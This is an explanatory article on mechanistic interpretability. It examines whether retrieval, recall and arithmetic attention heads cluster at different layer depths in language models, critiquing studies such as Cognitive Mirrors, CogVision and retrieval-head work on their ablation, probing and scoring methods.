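# Whether attention heads for retrieval, recall and arithmetic sit at different depths in language models

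## Attention heads, layers and what the claim says

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing many heads. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still favour for close study, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, while Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads in total. Several research groups now report that heads with different functions sit at different depths, with heads that find information in the prompt in one part of the stack and heads that matter for arithmetic in another.

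*Cognitive Mirrors* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families, reports that retrieval heads "cluster primarily in the middle layers", while heads for mathematical calculation appear more often in higher layers. Whether this view is right depends a good deal on what it means, and to understand it, readers need to know roughly how a transformer works.

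### From a prompt to the next token

A decoder-only transformer, the design behind the GPT and Llama models, produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the steps. The model first looks up a vector for each token of the prompt in an embedding matrix. At each token's position this vector begins a running sum, the residual stream. Every layer then adds to the sum twice, first with the outputs of its attention heads and then with the output of its MLP block, a small network that transforms the information at each position separately. In the notation of *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), for position *t* and layer *ℓ*:

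$$r_t^{(\ell+1)} = r_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}$$

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, the model picks a token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text.

MLP blocks never look sideways, so only the heads carry information from one position to another. The output of one head at position *i* is

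$$h_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V\Big) W_O$$

where *x_j* is the residual stream at position *j* as the head receives it. The matrix *W_V* compresses that vector into a much shorter one, the value, often 64 or 128 numbers long. The attention weight *a_ij* says how much position *i* takes from position *j*; the weights for one position add up to one. The output projection *W_O* then expands the weighted sum of values back to the full width of the stream. The weights themselves come from a separate comparison:

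$$a_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_i W_Q\,(X_{\le i} W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The subscripted *X* is the stack of stream vectors for all positions up to and including *i*, and *d_h* is the number of entries in each of the head's short vectors. The query comes from position *i*, and each of these positions has a key. The better a key matches the query, the larger its weight.

A head's query and key matrices determine which positions it attends to, while its value and output matrices determine what it writes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) based their analysis in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* on this separation. Anyone can plot and read an attention pattern, but the vector that the head moves need not correspond to anything a person could name, as *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) points out. This makes it tempting to judge a head by its attention pattern.

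*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that, across Mistral-7B's heads and 102,400 queries, 60 per cent of all attention weight fell on "sink" tokens, which absorb weight without supplying content. The share was highest in the early layers. At the layers tested, spreading a head's sink weight evenly over its 64 most recent tokens did more damage than silencing the head. Attention weights need careful interpretation because a head whose weight falls on sink tokens is close to idle, even if it appears to attend strongly.

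The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs are added to the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, the final logits can be split into contributions from the original embedding, each head and each MLP block. Researchers can therefore measure how much a single head adds directly to the score of the right answer, though this leaves out the head's effect through later components. Models have different numbers of layers, so comparing them requires relative depth, which is a layer's index divided by the number of layers. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 48 of 96 both have a relative depth of 0.5.

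### Retrieval, recall and calculation

Retrieval means finding or copying information that is in the prompt. For example, to complete "The locker code is 7314. Anna went to lunch. The locker code is", the model has to get the number from the earlier text, because general knowledge doesn't help.

Recall means producing information that training stored in the model's weights. The prompt "The capital of Australia is" contains no trace of Canberra.

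Calculation means producing the result of an arithmetic operation, as in "17 + 26 =". Ma and colleagues define the three functions in almost the same way, but their definition of retrieval also covers external sources, and their definition of recall also covers knowledge of procedures.

The three categories overlap. A model may well have memorised the answer to "2 + 2 =", which makes answering it recall. Answering "17 + 26 =" involves some retrieval, because something must carry the 17 and the 26 to the position where the answer will appear. A head that carries them is a retrieval head if we classify heads by what they do, but an arithmetic head if we classify them by whether the sum fails without them. "Arithmetic head" therefore has to mean any head that matters for calculation, whatever it does there, and "retrieval head" means little without the measure on which the head scores highly.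 Much of the disagreement about depth may come from studies labelling the same head differently.

### Ablation, patching and probes

In ablation, researchers remove or suppress a component and measure what the model can no longer do. For an attention head, they replace its output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. Zeros can put the model in a state that never occurred in training, so some of the damage may come from that unfamiliar state rather than from losing the head. Ablation can also make a head with a real role look dispensable, because later components sometimes compensate for its loss, which Ferrando and colleagues describe as self-repair.

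Ablation is also easy to implement incorrectly. The output projection mixes the heads of a layer, so zeroing a slice of the attention block's output after the projection removes part of every head's contribution instead of removing one head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in an existing implementation and measured how much it changed the results on GPT-2 small. Across all 144 heads, the effects under the wrong and correct methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

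Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output it gave on another prompt. If the swap changes the model's answer from "Italy" to "France", the component carried information that determines which answer the model gives. The two prompts usually share a template and differ in one fact, so the method shows which components carry that fact but not how the model processes the rest of the sentence. How much it reveals depends on the second prompt.

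A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label, such as whether a model is retrieving or calculating, from the model's internal activations. High accuracy shows that the activations carry information about the label, but not that the model uses it, because a probe observes the model without intervening on it, unlike ablation and patching. A powerful enough probe may also partly learn the task by itself.

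### Three claims in one sentence

"Heads for retrieval and for arithmetic sit at different depths" contains three claims, and readers can easily take evidence for one of them as evidence for all three.

The *specialisation* claim is that some heads matter much more for one function than for others. It does not depend on depth, since specialised heads could be scattered across all the model's layers.

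The *separation* claim holds that, within a model, the depth distributions of the specialised sets differ. The claim is statistical, so the distributions can still overlap a great deal. In the 28-layer model examined in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025), heads that prefer recall tasks cluster in shallower layers and heads that prefer reasoning tasks appear deeper, but layers 7 to 16, more than a third of the stack, show mixed activity. In that study, 74 per cent of the heads had a significant preference for one kind of task, so its idea of specialisation is much looser than that of Ma and colleagues, who describe small sets of heads.

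The *universality* claim holds that a head's function determines its depth in the same way across models. It is the strongest of the three claims and the one readers tend to remember. Ma and colleagues assert something close to it when they report layered organisation across architectures. Yet *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) scored the heads of two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models for long-range retrieval and found high scores almost exclusively in the latter half of the layers, not in the middle. The two studies used different models and different measures (a retrieval score in one, a classifier in the other), and comparing them is not enough to determine which difference explains the discrepancy in depth.

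### Why some ordering is expected anyway

Part of the pattern follows from the architecture. A head reads the residual stream as it stands when its layer begins, so it can use only what earlier layers have written. If one step depends on the result of another, it must therefore happen in a later layer.

Induction heads are the standard case. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, an induction head raises the score of B. It can find B because a head in an earlier layer has already written, at each position, what the previous token was. Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers without MLP blocks and found induction heads only in those with at least two attention layers. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) includes the same dependence in its definition of a circuit, in which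 one head writes some structure into the residual stream and a later head reads it.

To add 17 and 26 at the answer's position, a model must first move both numbers there. Retrieving the numbers should therefore come before adding them, however the model was trained.

But this argument fixes only the order of the steps, not their depth, so it doesn't fully support the claim "retrieval in the middle, calculation later." Information stays in the stream until some layer deletes it, so the operands could arrive at relative depth 0.2 or 0.6 and still be in time. When the retrieved text is itself the answer, as with the locker code, no later step needs it, and the head that fetches it may sit near the top. The argument also gives no reason to expect recall before retrieval or the reverse, since in general neither depends on the other.

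Models do not always keep to the expected order, either. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-J and Llama 3 8B questions of up to four steps, each depending on the previous answer. To find the layer at which each fact became readable, they copied internal states into a different prompt and let the model continue. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, but the first intermediate fact became readable at the subject of the question only from layer 5.6. Two-step questions showed no such inversion.

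They attribute this to shallow MLP layers recalling many related facts at once and deeper attention layers then selecting among them. The result is consistent with the rule that a head reads only what earlier layers wrote, because a fact may be readable without the model using it. But it suggests that the steps a person would take to solve a problem are a poor guide to which layers a model uses to solve it.

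### The 2024 survey and its map of stages

The idea that a model's functions are ordered by depth predates current models. Researchers who probed BERT, an earlier transformer, found parts of speech and sentence structure in lower layers than semantic roles, roughly the order used in a hand-built language-processing pipeline. For heads in decoder-only models, later work cites the survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* by Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024). They sorted the heads that other researchers had named into four stages taken from cognitive neuroscience and psychology.

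| Stage | What it covers | Depth that the survey's tables give |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Recalling | Recall from the weights | Middle; "memory heads" shallow or middle |
| In-Context Identification | Reading the prompt, including retrieval heads | No table |
| Latent Reasoning | Inference and arithmetic, including induction heads | No table |
| Expression Preparation | Turning a result into output | Deep; "coherence heads" middle or deep |

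Zheng and colleagues then divided the stack into thirds (for GPT-2 small, layers 1 to 4, 5 to 8 and 9 to 12) and plotted the four stages against these thirds in a diagram. They cautioned that the pattern covers "only the majority of cases" and that models sometimes return to recalling or to reading the prompt at deeper layers, for instance in multiple-choice questions.

The survey's map provides little evidence about retrieval and arithmetic. Its stages come from a theory of human thought, and its heads come from studies that used different methods on different models, including toy transformers. The survey has tables of layer positions for the other stages, but not for the two that matter most here, the one with the retrieval heads and the one with arithmetic. Under arithmetic, it lists little more than heads that increase an ordinal number by one. The classification is also inconsistent.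 The catalogue places "subject heads" and "relation heads" under In-Context Identification, but a worked example a few pages later places them under Knowledge Recalling. Zheng and colleagues concede that their stages may overlap, and that hardly anyone had checked whether a head found in one model series has the same function in another.

Later studies still built on the survey's suggestion about depth. Ma and colleagues cite the survey as their reason for giving the classifier the average output of each head's whole layer as well as the head's own output. The suggestion therefore influenced the design of a classifier that was later used to produce findings about depth.

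Other studies have also mapped heads by depth for single tasks. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-8B, heads that mark boundaries between logical blocks sit in the early layers, "transmission" heads sit in the middle, and heads that attend to the words "True" and "False" in the prompt peak from the middle into the late layers. The heads in this last group perform retrieval, since they find information in the prompt, and they are the deepest of the three groups.

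### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs a measure of function that does not depend on depth. This is difficult because layer position can bias attention scores, direct contributions to the answer, ablation effects and classifiers. If a measure gives late layers higher scores for every function, it will place arithmetic heads late whether or not arithmetic differs from the other functions.

It also needs a control for layer. The usual one is a layer-matched control, which uses random sets of heads with the same number in each layer as the set under test. Huang used this control with GPT-2 small on the task of continuing a repeated sequence of four words. Of the five heads with the largest effect, four were in the first two layers and one was in the last. On examples not used to choose them, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average.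 The average drop was 0.029 for random heads from anywhere in the model and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. Layer therefore made some difference, but the choice of heads within those layers made far more.

It is unclear whether the five heads were *specialised* for copying. Their advantage on copying over a simple addition task was only marginal (p = 0.078), and it shrank in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). Huang had to use log-probability for that comparison because GPT-2 small got none of the additions right, so its accuracy could not fall any further. Tests of arithmetic heads in other small models will have the same problem.

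Matching replacement heads by layer may not be enough. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, adds a stricter control in which each replacement head also attends to the image by a similar amount. The number of random sets also matters, because the smallest possible p-value is about 0.05 with 20 sets and 0.004 with 250.

A layer-matched control supports the specialisation claim but cannot settle the separation claim, because it holds depth fixed. To show that two sets of heads lie at different depths, researchers have to compare their distributions across layers with those the same measure produces when there is no function to find, for example after shuffling the task labels.

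A claim about language models in general needs evidence from more than one model, preferably from different families. Ma and colleagues note that models in the same family show similar patterns of important heads, so their six models are closer to three independent cases. But results can differ even within a family. Huang ran the same procedure on GPT-2 small and on DistilGPT2, a smaller model of the same architecture family, and only the heads selected in DistilGPT2 passed the test of whether they were specific to copying.

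## Classifiers trained on the outputs of heads

The claim that retrieval heads sit in the middle layers and arithmetic heads higher up comes mainly from *Cognitive Mirrors*, which Ma and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in December 2025. They trained a classifier to tell from the outputs of a model's heads whether the model was retrieving, calculating or doing one of six other things. Then they worked out which heads the classifier had relied on. A head's "importance" in this study therefore means how much the classifier relied on it, not how much the language model did.

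### From 570 questions to a score for each head

Ma and colleagues began with 750 questions from five benchmarks, including GSM8K (school arithmetic problems in words), AQuA (algebra) and e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another). GPT-4o broke each question into short subquestions and labeled each subquestion with one of eight functions: retrieval, knowledge recall, semantic understanding, syntactic understanding, mathematical calculation, logical reasoning, inference and decision-making. Three annotators removed incoherent breakdowns and corrected labels. The resulting dataset, CogQA, has 570 questions and 3,402 subquestions.

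In one of these questions, a newspaper subscription normally costs 80 dollars and comes with a 45 per cent discount. Finding the price and finding the percentage count as retrieval. Working out the discount in dollars (36) and the final price (44) count as calculation. The prompt for each subquestion includes the earlier subquestions and their answers. To produce the 44, the model therefore has to retrieve the 80 and the 36 from its prompt as well as subtract, and the calculation label covers both steps.

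For each of the model's answers, another model (o4-mini) selected up to five tokens that carried the meaning. Ma and colleagues averaged each head's output over those tokens and appended the average output of all the heads in the same layer. A linear map then reduced each head's feature to 64 numbers. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, this gave 65,536 numbers, which all went into a single small network with one hidden layer of 512 units. Test accuracy ranged from 75 per cent for Yi-1.5-6B to 85 per cent for Qwen3-8B. The features cover only the answer tokens, so a head that acts earlier, while the model reads the question, can affect the result only through later components that use its output.

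The importance of head feature *j* for function *c* is

$$I_c(j) = \mathbb{E}\left[f_j \cdot \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial f_j}\right]$$

where *f_j* is the feature and *s_c* is the classifier's logit for that function. The gradient gives the change in the logit for a small change in the feature. Multiplying it by the feature itself gives a rough estimate of how much of the logit would vanish if the feature were zero. The average runs over the whole dataset.

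For each function, Ma and colleagues ranked the heads by importance and kept those before the "elbow", the point where the curve of importance scores flattens. The table shows the heads they kept for retrieval, recall and arithmetic, both as a count and as a share of all heads in the model.

| Model | Retrieval heads | Recall heads | Math heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 118 (11.5%) | 105 (10.3%) | 59 (5.8%) |
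| Llama-3.2-3B | 62 (9.2%) | 95 (14.1%) | 35 (5.2%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 115 (10.0%) | 119 (10.3%) | 61 (5.3%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 94 (8.2%) | 115 (10.0%) | 99 (8.6%) |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 134 (8.7%) | 200 (13.0%) | 167 (10.9%) |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 90 (8.8%) | 118 (11.5%) | 67 (6.5%) |

Ma and colleagues call these sets sparse, and each one is fairly small. But the eight sets for Llama-3.1-8B add up to 828 heads, so most of the model's heads belong to at least one set unless the sets overlap a lot.

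The number of heads assigned to each function also depends on the cut-off. With a fixed threshold of 0.01, Llama-3.1-8B has about 66 retrieval heads, the most of any function, and about 35 inference heads, the fewest. With the elbow cut-off, it has more inference heads (139) than retrieval heads (118). The choice of cut-off may also change how deep each function's heads appear to sit, but Ma and colleagues do not compare depth under different cut-offs.

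### The evidence for depth

The depth finding rests on heatmaps that plot heads against layers and show importance by colour. Ma and colleagues draw their conclusion from the heatmap for Llama-3.1-8B, and describe the math heads only as appearing "more frequently in higher layers". They don't report the average layer of the retrieval heads or the math heads, or the number of heads per layer, and they don't test whether the two distributions differ. How strong a separation they mean is unclear, because "more frequently" could describe anything from a slight difference to a complete separation.

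The study gives no depth for recall, so it does not show where recall falls relative to retrieval and calculation.

An appendix has heatmaps for the other five models, and its commentary discusses how sparse the important heads are and how similar the maps look within a model family. Ma and colleagues' written argument for universality is therefore mostly about sparsity, and readers have to judge by eye whether the depth pattern repeats. Other measures don't obviously agree. For example, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* places heads that fetch facts from the prompt in the middle to late layers of Qwen3-8B, one of the six models.

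A further difficulty is that the layer's average is part of every head's feature. Written out for head *m* in layer *ℓ*, the importance score splits into two terms:

$$I_c(\ell,m) = \mathbb{E}\left[h_{\ell,m} \cdot \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial h_{\ell,m}}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[g_\ell \cdot \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial g_\ell}\right]$$

The first term concerns the head's own output, *h*, and the second concerns the layer's average, *g*, with the gradient taken through the copy attached to this head. All heads in a layer share the same average, so a head that writes nothing relevant can still score highly if its layer as a whole is informative. When that happens, heads in the same layer tend to score highly together on the heatmap, which makes function appear linked to layer. *Cognitive Mirrors* does not separate the two terms, so it isn't clear how much of the reported pattern comes from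 individual heads rather than whole layers.

### What happens when the heads are gone

Ma and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the high-scoring heads by a tiny factor, such as 0.001, to check that these heads matter to the language model. They compared the resulting damage with the damage from suppressing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

The result for retrieval is convincing. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on retrieval subquestions was 84.71 per cent with random heads masked and 8.24 per cent with the retrieval heads masked. Masking the retrieval heads lowered accuracy more than masking random heads in all six models, though in Qwen3-4B the gap was only 20 points (64.71 against 84.71 per cent).

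The results for calculation are much more mixed. Masking the math heads of Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy on calculation subquestions to 66.17 per cent, compared with 83.08 when random heads were masked. The corresponding figures were 16.92 and 36.32 for Yi-1.5-9B, and 53.23 and 60.20 for Qwen3-8B. But Llama-3.2-3B did better with its math heads masked than with random heads masked, at 80.10 against 69.65, and Yi-1.5-6B scored 43.78 in both cases. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 201 calculation questions, which would make the reversal in Llama-3.2-3B a difference of 21 answers. That is probably too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions, but a different draw of random heads might have changed it. Ma and colleagues report no error bars, and wrote in the conference's checklist, "We believe that our experiment does not require this."

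The random heads came from any layer and were not matched by layer to the math heads. If the math heads of Llama-3.2-3B are in late layers, a random set will contain more early heads, and removing an early head disturbs everything computed after it. Masking random heads could then do more damage for reasons unrelated to arithmetic, so the reversal isn't good evidence against late math heads. But the comparison also fails to show that the selected heads in this model matter for calculation in particular.

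The accuracy measure may also explain some of the apparent resilience of calculation. Ma and colleagues count an answer as unaffected if it stays close to the model's original answer, for instance if ROUGE, a measure of shared words, exceeds 0.6. "The discounted subscription costs 46 dollars" shares five of its six words with the correct sentence, so an answer with the wrong number can still count as unaffected. Retrieval answers are often whole phrases, and their loss would be easier to detect with such a measure.

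A side experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that many of the math heads contribute little. Masking only the 30 highest-scoring math heads of Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy to 67.16 per cent, and masking all 59 reduced it to 66.17. Masking the other 29 therefore lost about two more answers out of 201, yet those heads add to the impression on a heatmap that math heads sit in late layers. The depth of the top 30 would be more informative, but the paper does not report it. Ma and colleagues also observe that calculation and inference hold up better under masking than retrieval and recall, and suggest that some functions are spread more broadly across the model. If calculation is one of them, it makes less sense to ask which layer it sits in.

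### Retrieval heads and recall heads

Masking the heads linked to one function and then testing a different function checks specialisation better than masking random heads does. Ma and colleagues did this for retrieval and recall in two models.

In Qwen3-8B, each set of heads mattered most for its own function. Recall accuracy was 30.30 per cent without the recall heads and 57.58 per cent without the retrieval heads. Retrieval accuracy was 71.18 per cent without the recall heads and 38.24 per cent without the retrieval heads.

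Only half of this held in Llama-3.1-8B. Masking the recall heads left retrieval accuracy at 75.29 per cent, but masking the retrieval heads reduced recall accuracy to 33.33, slightly below the 38.38 it reached with the recall heads masked. On COMET, a learned score developed for judging translations, recall instead scored lower without the recall heads (56.93) than without the retrieval heads (72.05). The recall accuracy figures fit a set of 99 questions, in which case they would differ by only five answers, so both orderings are weak evidence. Recall accuracy was clearly much lower without the retrieval heads than with random heads masked (83.84), perhaps because every recall question comes with a main question that the model has to read, and often with earlier answers too. Some heads may also belong to both sets.

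No such cross-test exists for retrieval and calculation, the pair on which the depth claim depends. The closest evidence is a single worked example, in which a model solved two simultaneous equations with its math heads masked. It still wrote fluently and correctly factored 27 and 4, but then gave 4 × 27 as 100.

Ma and colleagues also masked the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B through whole chains of subquestions. Accuracy on the later steps, which involved calculation, inference, logical reasoning and decision-making, fell to zero. They interpret this as a hierarchy in which higher functions build on lower ones, which would agree with the argument that a model must fetch numbers before it can add them. Another explanation is that a model missing 118 important heads can do very little of any kind. Without figures for masking random heads in this experiment, the two explanations are hard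 to tell apart.

### The drops on longer tasks

The best evidence for the math heads comes from tests outside CogQA. On 100 GSM8K problems, scored only on the exact answer, masking the math heads cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 82 to 38 per cent. Accuracy also fell in the other three models tested, from 64 to 34 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B, 94 to 34 in Qwen3-8B and 91 to 37 in Qwen3-4B. On 49 questions whose answers appear word for word in a paragraph, masking the retrieval heads cut accuracy from 57.14 per cent to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and from 57.14 to 14.29 per cent in Qwen3-8B.

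Effects this large make it implausible that the classifier picked unimportant heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, masking the math heads did less harm than masking random heads on CogQA, but it nearly halved the score on GSM8K. The stricter scoring probably explains some of this difference. The length of GSM8K solutions may also contribute, since one mistake partway through makes the result wrong.

But unlike CogQA, neither of these tests has a random-head control. Removing 59 random heads from Llama-3.1-8B might also hurt it on multi-step problems. GSM8K also isn't a pure test of calculation, because the model must read the problem, find the numbers and keep track of them.

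The reverse experiment supports the same conclusion. Ma and colleagues shifted the outputs of heads along the direction that separates correct from incorrect answers. Shifting either the math heads or the semantic heads of Llama-3.1-8B raised its GSM8K score from 82 to 84.

### Math heads in models that also see

A second study, by an overlapping team, tried a similar approach on models that take images as well as text and reached a different conclusion about depth. *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that math heads are "dispersed throughout the network", while inference heads appear more often in higher layers.

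Their dataset, CogVision, has 1,409 questions and 5,744 subquestions from benchmarks of visual reasoning. The eight functions include three for vision, and the models are two each from the InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma families. The main change in method is that each head gets its own probe for each function:

$$p_\theta(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\langle \theta, x\rangle)$$

The probe is a simple classifier that maps a weighted sum of a head's output to a value between 0 and 1. For the math probe, the positive examples are head outputs from correctly answered math subquestions, and an equal number of negative examples come from correctly answered subquestions of other kinds. A head's score is the accuracy of its probe and doesn't use gradients. Fewer than 7 per cent of the heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored above 0.9 on the eight functions together, and about 2 per cent did so for math.

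Jiang and colleagues tested robustness more carefully. Their maps barely changed across three random seeds, different numbers of answer tokens, or different models for selecting those tokens, but changed noticeably when the prompt left out the main question or the earlier subquestions. A head's score therefore depends partly on what else is in the prompt, which makes it harder to assign the head a fixed function, let alone a fixed depth for that function.

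They also ran the comparison that *Cognitive Mirrors* lacks, scoring heads with and without the layer's average. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, math accuracy was 2.43 per cent after they masked the math heads selected using the layer's average. It was 85.37 per cent after they masked the heads selected without it, and 92.68 per cent after they masked random heads. Without the layer's average, the method mostly failed to find the heads that math accuracy depended on.

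This result has two possible explanations. The heads that matter for math may be concentrated in certain layers, and the layer's average may help a noisy probe find them. Or the average may raise the scores of all heads in a few informative layers, so that masking "the top 10 per cent of heads" nearly deletes those layers, which might impair almost any task. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since a probe for an uninformative head can always use the layer's average and score as well as that average allows. A cross-test on other functions, with the same number of heads removed from the same layers, would be needed to settle the question. Either way, when a probe uses the layer's average, the depth of the heads it identifies is not an independent finding.

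### Why the two studies might disagree

The difference between the models may not explain the different results. The language part of a model that handles images is a transformer much like the ones in *Cognitive Mirrors*, so it would be odd if training on images alone had scattered a function that was tightly localised before. Such a model does have to count the objects it sees, though, and the heads for that might be in different places from the heads that add numbers in a text.

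The math category is also broader in CogVision than in CogQA. In CogQA it covers arithmetic and other mathematical operations, and CogVision adds counting, comparison and "pattern-based quantitative reasoning". A broader category should give a more scattered set of heads if its parts rely on different heads. For example, CogVision classes both a cylinder-counting question and a question about an odds ratio as math, but the model may process them in largely different ways.

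The change in how heads are scored seems the most important difference. Suppose that three heads, in layers 5, 15 and 25, all carry the same signal that the model is doing math. Separate probes will give all three the same high accuracy, so the signal will look dispersed. A joint classifier needs the signal only once, so it can put most of its weight on the head in layer 25 and very little on the others, which will make the model's math heads look late. Both results are valid answers to different questions, but the joint classifier understates how widely information is spread, while separate probes count every copy of it.

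*Attention in Space* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to an experiment that could separate these explanations. It again uses the joint classifier and the gradient score, but on models with vision, including the same Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 models that Jiang and colleagues used. If math heads were in late layers of these models, the score would be the likely cause of the disagreement. The paper includes heatmaps for eight functions in six models but gives no depth for any of them. It is about spatial reasoning, and only 138 of its 3,759 subquestions are about math.

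The studies may also disagree less than their wording suggests. Like Ma and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues describe heatmaps without giving a distribution over layers. A heatmap with math heads at every depth and somewhat more of them near the top would fit both descriptions.

### Readable is not the same as used

Probes are better at showing by what depth information is available than where the model produced it, because they show only what is readable and information persists in the residual stream. If layer 10 writes information that reveals the task, any later head that reads that part of the stream may pass it on, and a probe on a head in layer 25 will then succeed even though the model produced the information fifteen layers earlier.

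Abstract labels may be easier to predict from late layers in general. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) used probes on single heads to predict reasoning behaviours in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The heads that gave accurate predictions were more common in deeper layers, though some were in the middle. The labels described ways of reasoning, not arithmetic operations. If many abstract labels are easiest to predict from late heads, finding math heads in late layers is only weak evidence of anything specific to math.

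A probe may also succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the function. The answer to a calculation is usually a number, and in the discount example the only token that o4-mini selected was "36". A classifier could therefore identify calculation quite well by detecting numbers, but not perfectly, because retrieval answers may be numbers too. The source of the question is another possible clue, since calculation labels in CogQA presumably come mostly from the two mathematical benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues found that the wording and length of their subquestions overlapped widely between functions, which rules out the crudest shortcuts but not the use of numbers or question source.

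Interventions can test whether a model uses the information a probe reads, and sometimes they show that it does. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, masking the selected math heads reduced accuracy on 200 questions from Clevr-Math, a benchmark of arithmetic problems about pictured objects, from 94 per cent to zero. In InternVL3-8B, accuracy fell from 93 per cent to 13. The masking method probably explains part of these large drops. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the output of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's math heads with those heads' average output for a different function, instead of shrinking it to almost nothing, the model still answered 34.15 per cent of CogVision's math subquestions correctly, compared with 2.43 per cent under masking.

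In other models, the same procedure found heads that hardly mattered. InternVL3-2B's score on Clevr-Math rose from 20 to 29 per cent when its math heads were masked. On CogVision's own math questions, the effects of masking math heads and random heads did not differ significantly in two of the six models. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Jiang and colleagues masked the 10 per cent of its heads whose outputs let probes most accurately detect that the model was doing math. Its math accuracy was then 72.55 per cent, compared with 72.94 per cent when the same number of random heads were masked.

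## Scores based on where heads look

A retrieval head has to attend to the part of the prompt that contains the information, so researchers can find such heads directly from attention patterns, without training a classifier. They can't find arithmetic heads this way, because the answer isn't in the prompt. For example, "17 + 26 =" doesn't contain 43. Researchers can therefore use attention scores to test the claim that retrieval heads cluster in the middle layers, but not the claim that arithmetic heads sit above them.

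### The copy-paste score

The term "retrieval head" comes from the preprint *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), where it refers to heads that copy text from a long prompt into the answer.

They found these heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which they hid a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and then asked the model about it. One needle gave the best thing to do in San Francisco as eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. The model can't have learned this in training, so a correct answer has to come from the prompt.

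As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if the token belongs to the needle and the head's largest attention weight falls on that same token inside the needle. The score is

$$S_{\text{copy}}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where *k* is the set of tokens in the needle and *g_h* is the set of tokens that head *h* copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues used three needles, 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and ten positions for the needle within the text. This made about 600 tests per model, and a head's final score is its average over them.

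In models from four families, between 45 and 73 per cent of heads scored zero, and only about 3 to 6 per cent scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head. That threshold is low, since a head passes it by copying one needle token in ten. In a version of Llama-2-7B trained for long prompts, 12 heads copied at least part of the needle in every context, while weaker heads responded only to particular phrases, such as the one about the sandwich.

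Wu and colleagues then masked the highest-scoring heads. With 50 heads masked, about 5 per cent of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 per cent. Masking random heads lowered scores much less. As more of the highest-scoring heads were masked, the model first left out part of the needle, for instance the park but not the sandwich, and later invented an answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.

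The same heads matter for arithmetic, at least in word problems. Masking them in Mistral-7B-Instruct clearly hurt its performance on reasoning benchmarks, including GSM8K, when the model wrote out its reasoning, and the errors suggested that it had missed information in the question. Masking made little difference when the model had to answer immediately. Wu and colleagues suggest that direct answers come from knowledge stored in the MLP blocks. For GSM8K, it is at least as likely that the score was already too low to fall much, because a model of this size probably solves few of these problems without writing out the steps. Either way, a study that looked for arithmetic heads by ablating heads while the model wrote out solutions would also pick up many retrieval heads.

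Wu and colleagues claim that retrieval heads exist in every model tested, are few, are already present before long-context training, respond to context, and cause retrieval. None of these properties concerns depth, and the scores of models from different families had correlations below 0.1. Any support for the idea that retrieval heads sit in the middle must therefore come from other evidence.

### What the score misses

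The copy-paste score can miss heads that retrieve and give credit to heads that don't.

The rule counts only a head's largest weight. A head that puts 60 per cent of its attention on a sink token and the other 40 per cent on the right word in the needle gets no credit, although it may be moving that word effectively. Sink tokens receive most of the attention weight in Mistral-7B, so this may happen often.

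A head's score also rises when it attends to the word the model is about to write, even if the head didn't help choose that word. By the last few layers, the residual stream may already contain the next word. A late head could then match that word to its copy in the needle after earlier heads have retrieved it, which would make retrieval heads seem deeper than they are. Masking many heads together doesn't show which of them retrieved the word.

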